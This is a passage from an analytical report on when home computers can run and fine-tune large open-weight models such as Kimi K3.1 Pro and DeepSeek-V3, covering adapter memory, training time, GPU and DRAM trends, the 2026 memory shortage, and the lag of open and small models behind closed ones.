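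DeepSeek-V3's score on a multiple-choice test rose from 58.3% to 79.3% after training on medical questions. A much smaller DeepSeek model scored 48.1% after the same kind of training. The developers call these results evidence that the system works, since the training used single datasets of at most 20,000 examples. They also put the adapters on the attention layers, which was the worst placement in Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, so another placement might have produced a larger gain.

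The 1.2–1.3 TB of system memory is almost two bytes per parameter, which suggests that the experts were stored at 16 bits. At 4 bits, they would take up less than 400 GB, but the software would need to support training with 4-bit experts. This difference would matter even more for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Adapters for MoE models can also be large, because each expert has its own matrices. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in each of 92 layers. Giving every expert its own rank-16 adapter would add 26 billion parameters, which would need about 420 GB with gradients and optimizer state. Thinking Machines Lab divides the rank by the number of experts active at a time. Kimi K3 has 16 active, which gives the rank of 1 and the 26 GB in the table above. A forecaster should therefore state the rank and which layers have adapters.

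The router also makes MoE models harder to train. It either picks an expert or leaves it out, so training provides no direct signal about how the unpicked experts would have performed. Rarely used experts also get few updates. If Kimi's router spread a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens evenly, each expert would process only 179,000 of them. With uneven routing, rarely used experts would process far fewer.

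In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that removing the least-used 25% of experts reduced the performance of the models they tested by more than 10%. This was a much worse result than Lasby and colleagues got on programming after deleting half the experts. During fine-tuning, He, Ding and colleagues keep two experts active for every token, so that what the model learns can collect in them. On four difficult tests, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 70.2% with this method and 66.3% with standard fine-tuning.

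Fine-tuning can also make an MoE model easier to run at home. *MELINOE* (Raje, Nayak and Joshi, 2026) trained models to reuse a smaller group of experts within each text, so that more of the needed experts were already in VRAM. This made generation with offloading 1.2–3 times as fast as with other efficient methods, without lowering scores on the tasks the models were trained for.

### How long training takes

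The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes another four, two to carry the error back through the layers and two to calculate the gradients of the weights. Full training therefore needs about six operations per parameter for each token. Adapter training skips the gradients of the fixed weights, so it needs slightly more than four. Recalculating activations adds two more in either case.

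training time = operations per token × tokens ÷ operations per second

Suppose a law firm wants to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on its contracts, which total 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words. With QLoRA and recalculated activations, each token takes 6 × 32 billion = 192 billion operations, so the whole set takes 1.92 × 10¹⁸ operations.

SlideDP's four RTX 4090s together performed 429–470 trillion useful operations per second, or about 110 trillion each. At that speed, one pass through the contracts takes 4.8 hours on one card. The newer RTX 5090, which has enough memory for this job, should be somewhat faster, although converting the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits for each calculation adds time. Three passes would take about 15 hours. The firm would probably want to try several learning rates, and each trial on the full set would take about another 15 hours.

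The table compares this estimate with those for other set-ups. For MoE models, operations are counted using active parameters. The speeds for full training on four cards come from SlideDP's operation rates.

| Training | Hardware | Tokens per second | Time for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 32 billion parameters | One card as fast as an RTX 4090, with 32 GB | 570 (calculated) | 4.8 hours |
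| All weights, 14 billion | One RTX 3090, system memory | 341 (measured) | 8 hours |
| All weights, 32 billion | Four RTX 4090s, 1 TiB of system memory | about 2,300 | 1.2 hours |
| All weights, 72 billion | Four RTX 4090s, 1 TiB of system memory | about 560 | 5 hours |
| Adapter, DeepSeek-V3 | Two 48 GB RTX 4090s, server processor, 1.3 TB of system memory | 40 (measured) | 2.9 days |
| Adapter, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Same method and operation rate, more memory | 14 (calculated) | 8 days |

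Newer versions of KTransformers may be faster. *KTransformers*, by noze, cites 3.7 iterations per second for DeepSeek-V3 on four RTX 4090s, 6–12 times as fast as comparable tools. But an iteration can cover any number of tokens, so training time can't be calculated from this figure alone.

Streaming Kimi K3.1 Pro's experts to a gaming card could in principle be much faster than running them on the CPU. Each pass of the experts over PCIe 5.0 takes 25 seconds, and a training step needs three passes, including one to recalculate activations. With 32,768 tokens per step, the transfers would allow 437 tokens per second, but an RTX 4090-class card could process only about 176, so training on 10 million tokens would take 16 hours. This assumes a PC with at least 1.6 TB of system memory and software that can train adapters on Kimi's 4-bit experts. For training an adapter on a fixed set of examples,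 installing enough memory is therefore a bigger obstacle than training time.

### Why reinforcement learning costs more

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The computer must generate the answers before training on them, and generation is the slow part on home hardware.

The adapter can be very small. Thinking Machines Lab matched full training on mathematics problems with adapters of rank 1. Each answer in this kind of training provides only about one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each therefore provides around 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters.

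LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports a full-scale example on 64 of NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre processors. The software that generated answers used up to about 225 GiB per processor, and the training software used about 155 GiB. Each processor had 277 GiB, too little for both at once, so the two alternated. The training software used 16-bit numbers and occupied roughly 10.7 TB across all 64 processors, almost seven times the size of Kimi K3's published files and far above the 1.6 TB minimum calculated for adapter training.

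Kimi K3's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 13 of 30 problems to 23 after 60 training steps, which took 12 hours. The test counted any answer longer than 4,096 tokens as wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to write shorter answers. Hosted training runs can be much smaller. Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* gives a cost of $65 for a run of about 20 steps.

The LMSYS run generated 64 answers per step, or up to 15.7 million tokens in total. A PC that held all of Kimi's experts in system memory would write about three tokens per second, so generating the answers one at a time would take two months. Generating all 64 together would help less than it does with an ordinary model. If the router picked experts at random, 64 tokens would use about 68% of the experts in each layer, and the PC would have to read almost a terabyte to produce one token for each answer.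 At DDR5 speeds, it would write five to six tokens per second in total and take about a month for the whole run, not counting training.

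## Measuring and projecting consumer hardware

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.5 TB of memory to run at home and slightly more to train an adapter. How soon home computers will have that much depends on how fast their memory grows and what it costs. The usual yardstick is NVIDIA's top gaming card, which has a long, well-documented history.

### Flagship gaming cards since 2017

The table gives the US launch price of each generation's flagship. It leaves out the RTX 3090 Ti, a 2022 update of the RTX 3090 with the same 24 GB of memory.

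| Card | Launch | Memory | Bandwidth | Launch price | Memory per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | March 2017 | 11 GB | 484 GB/s | $699 | 15.7 GB |
| RTX 2080 Ti | September 2018 | 11 GB | 616 GB/s | $999 | 11.0 GB |
| RTX 3090 | September 2020 | 24 GB | 936 GB/s | $1,499 | 16.0 GB |
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | $1,599 | 15.0 GB |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | $1,999 | 16.0 GB |

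Memory per card and launch price both nearly tripled between 2017 and 2025, so $1,000 bought about 16 GB at launch in both years. American consumer prices rose by roughly 30% over that period, so after inflation buyers got 3–4% more memory per dollar each year. In September 2026, the cheapest American sellers were asking $5,000 for the 2025 card, so $1,000 bought only 6.4 GB.

The yearly growth rate between two cards is:

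annual growth = (later memory ÷ earlier memory)^(1 ÷ years) − 1

From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, memory grew by a third in 4.35 years, or about 7% a year. Other starting points give very different growth rates.

| Starting card | Memory growth to the RTX 5090's launch | Memory growth to December 2026 | Bandwidth growth to the RTX 5090's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti (2017) | 14% | 12% | 18% |
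| RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 7% | 5% | 16% |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 13% | 7% | 28% |

Measuring from 2018 instead of 2020 more than doubles the growth rate of memory, because all the growth since 2017 came in two jumps and the larger one was in 2020. Part of that jump was only a change of name, since the RTX 3090 took over the role of the Titan RTX, a 24 GB card for enthusiasts that NVIDIA had launched in December 2018 at $2,499. Memory grew by less than 5% a year from the Titan RTX to the RTX 5090.

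The rates also depend on the end date. The second column ends at a launch, which is fair only if the next flagship arrives on time. NVIDIA has released flagships 18 to 28 months apart, and the RTX 5090 is now 22 months old, so a successor isn't overdue yet. The rates in the third column will keep falling until one is released.

A card's memory is the number of memory chips multiplied by the capacity of each. The RTX 4090 has twelve 2 GB chips and the RTX 5090 has sixteen, so the latest increase came from connecting more chips to the processor, which makes the processor larger and more expensive. Memory makers now also produce 3 GB chips, which would give a card with the RTX 5090's layout 48 GB. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card built around the same processor design, has 32 of these 3 GB chips, for 96 GB, and sold for more than $8,000 in 2025. NVIDIA could therefore build a gaming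 card with 96 GB, but it has a commercial reason not to, since professionals will pay more for that memory.

### Why computing power is a misleading guide

Computing power has grown much faster than memory. Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36–66%). For each quarter, it divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold by the money spent on them, in 2025 dollars. The 24 chips it covers are all for data centres. Performance per dollar grew about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

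Two chips that Epoch AI compares show how far memory has fallen behind. NVIDIA's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016, after inflation. The table adds memory figures from Matsuoka and from Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*

| | P100 | GB300 | Increase | Increase per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
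| Computing performance | – | – | about 200 times | about 37 times |
| Memory | 16 GB | 288 GB | 18 times | 3.3 times |
| Bandwidth | 732 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s | 11 times | 2 times |

Del Sozzo and colleagues found the same pattern across 18 years of NVIDIA's data-centre chips. Performance at 16-bit precision grew by 62% a year and memory by 23%. Among the best chips of each year, memory grew by 30% a year, but prices rose by 23%, so memory per dollar improved by only 5.8%. An older study, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), found that computing performance doubled every 2.3 years and memory capacity every four years.

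Gaming cards show a similar trend. The RTX 5090 performs about nine times as many 32-bit operations per second as the GTX 1080 Ti, and about three times as many per dollar of launch price, but its memory per dollar is almost the same.

Memory on gaming cards grew 7% a year from 2020 to 2025, a rate at which doubling takes ten years. Applying Epoch AI's 49% annual growth rate to memory would instead predict a doubling every 1.7 years. More computing power speeds up fine-tuning and the reading of long prompts, but it doesn't make room for more weights or do much to speed up a single user's answers.

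Even the growth of data-centre memory is a poor guide to gaming cards. Modern data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked next to the processor. Gaming cards use GDDR, a cheaper type in separate chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that capacity grew by 32% a year on data-centre cards with HBM and by about 18% on those with GDDR. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that HBM's price per gigabyte rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025. The market researcher TrendForce expects the newest version, HBM4, to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At that price, 32 GB of memory alone would cost NVIDIA $770–1,400.

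### Machines with more memory

Unified-memory machines have far more memory than gaming cards because their processors use the cheaper kinds found in laptops and phones. *Local Hardware and Model Bounds Database* tracks the most memory that a complete machine from Apple, AMD or NVIDIA has offered in each price band since 2020. The table combines the database's price bands with the manufacturers' bandwidth figures.

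| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395, such as the Framework Desktop | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | under $3,000 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $3,000–5,000 |
| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra, as launched in 2025 | 512 GB | 819 GB/s | $5,000–10,000 |

These bands record the best offer so far, so a particular machine may cost more today. Under $3,000, Apple currently offers at most 64 GB of memory, and NVIDIA's best option is still a PC with a 24 GB card. NVIDIA is also promoting laptops and small desktops with a new chip, RTX Spark, which supports up to 128 GB of unified memory, according to NVIDIA's *What teams buy when local inference outgrows dev-machine memory* (2026).

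A 128 GB machine is too small even for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is 166 GB as published. The 512 GB Mac Studio could hold about 900 billion parameters in Kimi K3's format, which is a third of that model. Four of these machines, at the launch price of $9,499 each, would have provided enough memory for Kimi K3.1 Pro for $38,000, but they would not satisfy a forecast that requires a single machine.

The Mac Studio also shows how quickly a trend can reverse. Its maximum memory grew 59% a year, from 128 GB in March 2022 to 512 GB in March 2025, but Apple then reduced it. The database keeps 512 GB as its record for 2026 and projects future capacity by fitting straight lines to such records. Since a record can never fall, this method ignores product withdrawals, which is a serious weakness in a year of shortage.

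An ordinary desktop can also hold a lot of system memory. In the Tideway paper, Wang and colleagues collected quotes for prebuilt desktops, and the cheapest with 128 GiB of memory cost less than $10,000.

| System memory | Cheapest desktop | Cost of each extra GiB since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GiB | under $10,000 | – |
| 256 GiB | about $26,000 | over $125 |
| 512 GiB | about $41,000 | about $59 |

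The steep rise after 128 GiB probably reflects the cost of the workstation processor and motherboard that machines of that size often need, as well as the price of memory. But the 512 GB Mac Studio cost less than a quarter as much in 2025 as a desktop with that much system memory costs now.

### What people own

Few people own machines like these. Wang and colleagues compared 2026 data from the Steam Hardware Survey with data on three groups of PCs that have an RTX 5090, the most expensive gaming card. Valve runs the survey monthly on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. The three groups are desktops on sale, PCs in the records of the benchmark 3DMark, and PCs in the records of the volunteer computing project BOINC. Wang and colleagues report that 99% of Steam machines have 16–64 GiB of system memory, as do 64–84% of the PCs in the RTX 5090 groups. At most 11% of the PCs in those groups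 have more than 128 GiB.

The 99% figure implies that almost no PCs have 8 GB, but some are still in use, so the figure is more reliable as evidence that very few gamers have more than 64 GiB. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* reports that 41.4% of machines in Valve's November 2026 figures had 16 GB and 37.4% had 32 GB.

The same survey covers VRAM, but its latest figures are suspect. HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026) gives these shares for November:

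| VRAM | Share of Steam machines |
|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% |
| 12 GB | 20.8% |
| 16 GB | 17.1% |
| 24 GB | 2.3% |

TechPowerUp reports a 17.7% share for 16 GB, down more than nine percentage points in a month, while 8 GB and 12 GB each gained about eight. Gamers did not replace millions of cards in November, and the survey's separate list of graphics cards shows no such change. TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug, and Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory. The earlier, higher figures may also have been wrong. In August, when 16 GB seemed to have become the new standard, Lilly (2026) warned in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* that the data might contain an anomaly.

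The share of Steam users with a 16 GB card is therefore uncertain, somewhere between about a sixth and a quarter. Either way, the typical gamer has 8 or 12 GB. By Epoch AI's formula, the KV cache and software overhead alone would need more memory than an 8 GB card has, so the owner would have to use a model with a smaller cache or process a shorter text.

The installed base also changes slowly. The most common card in November was the RTX 5070, with 12 GB and a share of only 3.7%. The RTX 3060, which NVIDIA launched in early 2021, was just behind it. New cards in this price range don't always have more memory than old ones. The main version of the GTX 1060 had 6 GB in 2016, and the RTX 5060 of 2025 has 8 GB. That is growth of about 3% a year. A forecast for half of all gamers should use a growth rate closer to this one than to the flagship's.

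### The memory shortage of 2026

Every machine described above uses DRAM, the type of chip used in system memory, unified memory, GDDR and HBM. Three companies make most of the world's supply, and in 2026 they moved most of their production capacity to HBM and server memory, according to Matsuoka. Demand from the largest cloud companies explains the shift. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projected that these companies' capital spending would rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory and flash storage taking 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Their spending on memory and flash would therefore more than double in 2027.

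Matsuoka reports that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026 and kept climbing in the second. TrendForce forecast further increases of 13–18% for the third quarter (TechNews, *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂*, 2026) and 10–15% for the fourth (Evertiq, *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens*, 2026). Even without the second-quarter rise, these increases would bring prices to about 2.5 times their level at the end of 2025.

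Revenue figures imply an even larger price rise. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments grew by only about 4%. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore about 4.5 times as high. Some of that increase may come from the shift towards HBM, which costs more per gigabyte, but most of it comes from higher memory prices.

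The supply of graphics memory for gaming cards is tightening. TrendForce's findings for the fourth quarter, summarised in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), show that manufacturers are phasing out GDDR6, the older type. Output of GDDR7, which the RTX 5090 uses, is limited because the most advanced production lines are going to server memory, and AI chips account for most of the demand for it. Some PC brands are considering a return to GDDR6 to save money. TrendForce also warns that the supply of system memory for PCs may shrink in 2027.

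Consumer products are already affected. Judd says NVIDIA's RTX 50 Super cards have apparently been cancelled and the RTX 60 series is rumored to be delayed. Leaks had suggested that some Super cards would have 24 GB, so a cancellation would deny that capacity to people who can't afford a flagship. The RTX 5090 has become scarce, and Apple has cut the Mac Studio's maximum memory.

New factories will add meaningful capacity only in 2027 and 2028, according to Matsuoka. In the meantime, supply to ordinary buyers could get worse. Han (2026) reports in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that the imbalance will grow in 2027 as manufacturers commit more of their output through long-term agreements. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (2026), Han cites industry sources who said in October that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink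 by 30–50% for two to three quarters.

Analysts expect prices to stop rising long before they fall. EconoTimes reports that TrendForce expects increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, which would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027. Matsuoka uses two longer-term scenarios, one in which HBM prices return to normal from 2028 and one in which the shortage lasts until 2030. The leadership of SK hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, has warned that the shortage could last until 2030, though the company is not a neutral forecaster because it profits from high prices.

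### A projection that mixes gaming and data-centre cards

Al Amin, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing AI*, offer a ready-made projection of GPU memory. They fitted a logistic curve to data from 2000 to 2025:

memory = *L* ÷ (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Memory grows almost exponentially at first, grows fastest at time *t*₀, and then slows as it approaches a ceiling, *L*. The constant *k* sets how quickly this happens. The curve levels off near 132 GB by 2030.

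The projection is already too low for data-centre chips. The paper's data end with a 141 GB chip, but the 288 GB GB300 was on sale in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent about $32 billion on it in the last quarter of that year.

The same figure is far too high for gaming cards. To reach 132 GB by the end of 2030, the flagship's memory would have to grow by about 43% a year from now on, more than twice the fastest rate in the table of gaming cards.

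Both errors come from the data, which begin with 64 MB graphics cards and end with AI accelerators. The series reaches 24 GB in 2015, five years before the GeForce line, and 80 GB by 2020, which no gaming card has reached yet. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from switching from one kind of product to another. A logistic fit also gives an unreliable ceiling when growth has not clearly begun to slow, because many ceilings fit the early part of the curve almost equally well.

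Another problem is that the paper's methods section describes a different technique, polynomial regression, on products from 1998 to 2000. The paper also presents its logistic curve next to guesses by Gemini and GPT-4 that memory might reach 1 TB by 2030. Forecasters would do better to track gaming cards separately, even though that leaves only five data points since 2017.

### Slow, middle and fast growth rates

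With so few data points, a range is more useful than a single fitted trend. The rates below are judgements based on the evidence in this section. The per-card rates suit forecasts about a single flagship gaming card, and the per-dollar rates suit forecasts with a price ceiling.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per flagship card | 5% a year | 10% a year | 18% a year |
| Time to double | 14 years | 7 years | 4 years |
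| Memory per dollar | 0% a year | 6% a year | 23% a year |
| Time to double | never | 12 years | 3 years |
| Prices back to their 2025 level | after 2030 | between 2028 and 2030 | by 2028 |

The slow rate for memory per card matches the growth since 2020, from 24 GB to 32 GB in a little over six years. That pace would continue if the shortage lasted until 2030 and NVIDIA kept its best memory for professional and data-centre products.

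The flagship's memory would grow at about the middle rate if it moved to 3 GB chips, and so to 48 GB, around four years after the RTX 5090's launch. This rate also fits the slower progress of memory chips. Ma and Patterson note that quadrupling the capacity of a single DRAM chip used to take three to six years, but that the latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten, or less than 15% growth a year.

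The fast rate is the highest that the flagship's history up to the RTX 5090's launch supports, and it is about the same as the growth rate of GDDR memory on data-centre cards. Memory chip capacity has recently grown more slowly than this, so NVIDIA would also have to put more chips on each card, as it already does on the RTX PRO 6000. Demand for running AI at home could give NVIDIA a reason to do so, particularly if unified-memory machines began to take its customers.

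The slow rate for memory per dollar reflects flagship cards, which at their launch prices offered no more memory per dollar in 2025 than in 2017. The middle rate is close to the 5.8% that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the best data-centre chips. The fast rate comes from ordinary system memory. Ma and Patterson report that the cost per gigabyte of DDR4 fell 46% between 2022 and 2025, so a dollar bought about 23% more memory each year. That rate may be hard to sustain because the period included a slump in memory prices, although Ma and Patterson expect ordinary DRAM prices to resume their long-term fall after the surge of 2026.

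Forecasters have to keep a return to normal prices separate from these rates because it can happen only once. If the RTX 5090's price fell from $5,000 to its launch price over four years, memory per dollar would rise by 26% a year without any technical progress, and then stop rising. Treating that recovery as a trend would be the same mistake as extrapolating the move from 16-bit to 4-bit weights.

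High-bandwidth flash, a new kind of memory, could make even the fast rates too low. It stacks the chips used in SSDs the way HBM stacks DRAM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB and deliver about 1,600 GB/s, so four stacks could store Kimi K3.1 Pro while using less than 320 watts. Flash is slow to begin each read and wears out with repeated writing, but a model's weights don't change while it runs or while a user trains an adapter. They propose it mainly for data centres, however, and a forecast for home computers shouldn't rely on it until a manufacturer announces a consumer product and a price.

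## Measuring how open models grow and how small models catch up

A forecast depends on both the memory in home machines and how the models change. The moving-frontier question depends on how fast the largest open models grow, and the fixed-capability question depends on how soon a small model performs as well as today's best.

### The largest open models since 2023

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) calls Meta's Llama 2 70B the first open model to approach the frontier. The table lists the most notable large releases since then, leaving out a few big research models that hardly anyone used. The last column gives the average growth from each release to Kimi K3.

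| Model | Weights published | Parameters | Yearly growth from then to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 70 billion | 3.4 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 2.6 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 2.5 times |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 2.7 times |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | – |

Moonshot AI says its models were the largest open models for nine of the twelve months before Kimi K3. DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in April 2026 with 1.57 trillion parameters, was the largest in the other three.

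The largest open model grew by a factor of 6.9 in the two years from 2024 to 2026, or about 2.6 times a year. The rate barely changes if the series starts with DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 instead, but it does depend on the end date, as it did for gaming cards. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same size as K3, so the rate from July 2024 to December 2026 is only about 2.3 times a year, and it will keep falling until someone publishes a larger model. Even the lower rate is far above the 5–18% a year projected for memory on flagship gaming cards.

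Download sizes have grown much more slowly than parameter counts. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits, which takes 810 GB, and Kimi K3's files are less than twice as large. The move to 4-bit weights offset most of the growth in parameters, but it didn't help home users who were already compressing models themselves. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 220 GB at 4 bits, so their memory requirement grew sevenfold between that model and Kimi K3.

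The number of active parameters, by contrast, fell and then rose. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 are mixtures of experts that use only 37 billion and 32 billion, so the largest open models became much faster to run for their size. That drop came from a single change of design, and the number has since started to rise again. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses 104 billion, more than three times as many as K2 and a slightly larger share of the total (3.7% instead of 3.2%). Over the past year, the bandwidth needed to run the largest open model has grown at least as fast as the memory needed.

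### Will the largest models keep growing?

Models could keep growing because training very large models to a given level of capability is taking less computing power. Moonshot AI estimates that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. Moonshot also has competition at this size. Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that Alibaba previewed a 2.4-trillion-parameter model three days after Moonshot announced K3.

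The best closed models may be larger than Kimi K3, which would leave open developers with a size gap to close. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they know. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters and Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion. The method is too crude to show that any closed model is larger than Kimi K3, since its 90% range for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15 trillion.

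There are also good reasons to expect open models to stop growing for a while. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 without growing, and Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka lists as the leading American open model, has 1.1 trillion parameters, well under half as many as Kimi. Few customers own the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for K3, and the memory shortage makes every extra parameter more expensive to serve. Developers could also choose to keep their largest models closed, or be required to. The US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it, according to the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

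The series consists of a few releases by three companies, so a decision by one company in Beijing or Hangzhou can change the trend. A forecaster might reasonably use growth of 2.6 times a year as the fast case and no growth for a year or two as the slow case.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The quality of open models is separate from their size. Most estimates express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open model does now.

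Raschka measures the lag on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes this index as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory comes from the design of school and university exams, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, explain how the same idea works for AI. Every model gets one number for its capability, and every test gets one for its difficulty and one for its slope, which is how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving guessing aside, an S-curve of this kind links them:

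expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A program then looks for the values that best fit all the published scores. This puts an old model and a new one on the same scale even if they have no test in common, which matters because models soon score close to 100% on most tests. The method assumes that a single number can describe a model.

For each open release, Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched or beat its score to when the open weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. For Kimi K3.1 Pro it was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag.

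Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It uses its own combined scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on the framework that Ho and colleagues describe. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the data and counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's best estimate has to be higher, which is closer to Raschka's rule. Epoch AI had previously found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

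Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months using a different kind of data, which comes from the evaluation group METR. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. In Mozilla's fit, this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74 times as long as open models can.

Open models lag further behind in some fields. Epoch AI puts the best open model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity and about seven months behind on a spatial reasoning test that uses photos of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute found a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

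The lag is also longer on tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and about 110 measurements of the time between the first closed model and the first open model to pass a given score. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The obvious explanation is that open developers train more heavily towards the public tests, but part of the difference may have other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to some questions from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, which may have raised its scores.

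These sources disagree about whether the gap is closing. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. Cloutier and colleagues argue that one continuous trend is misleading because each benchmark is specific to its period. They divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and find that the time open models took to catch up with an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next. These findings can both be true because a closed lab opens a new gap at the start of each era and others then close it, so the result depends on when the gap is measured. The halving is based on only three eras, though, which is very little to extrapolate from.

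All these figures are backward-looking. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) points out that a lag at one level of capability isn't the distance to the absolute frontier. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from three months ago, but that doesn't guarantee that an open model will match today's best closed model in three months.

### Models that fit on one gaming card

The best open models are too large for a home computer, so for most home users the lag that matters is that of small models. Epoch AI measured this lag in August 2025. It included open models of up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 period and up to 40 billion for the RTX 5090 period. It found candidate models on two public leaderboards and used scores from independent testers where it could, because developers' own figures tend to be slightly higher.

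For each of four measures, Epoch AI fitted one straight trend line to these models and another to the best models of any kind. The table gives the average lag on each measure, along with the highest scores in the data.

| Measure | Best gaming-card model | Best model of any kind | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 74% | 87% | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82% | 87% | 7.3 months |
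| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 53 | 69 | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes) | 1,382 | 1,461 | 12.4 months |

Results from individual models are consistent with the fitted lines. EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%.

The four results are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index included two of the other tests at the time. LM Arena is the only independent check on the index, and it gives the longest lag. It also shows small models improving faster, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier. If those rates continued from the scores in the table, small models would overtake the frontier in the spring of 2027. That can't happen, because a small model that led the ranking would itself be the frontier. At least one of the rates has to change, so a forecast should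 assume a constant lag rather than constant rates of improvement.

### The same comparison in 2026

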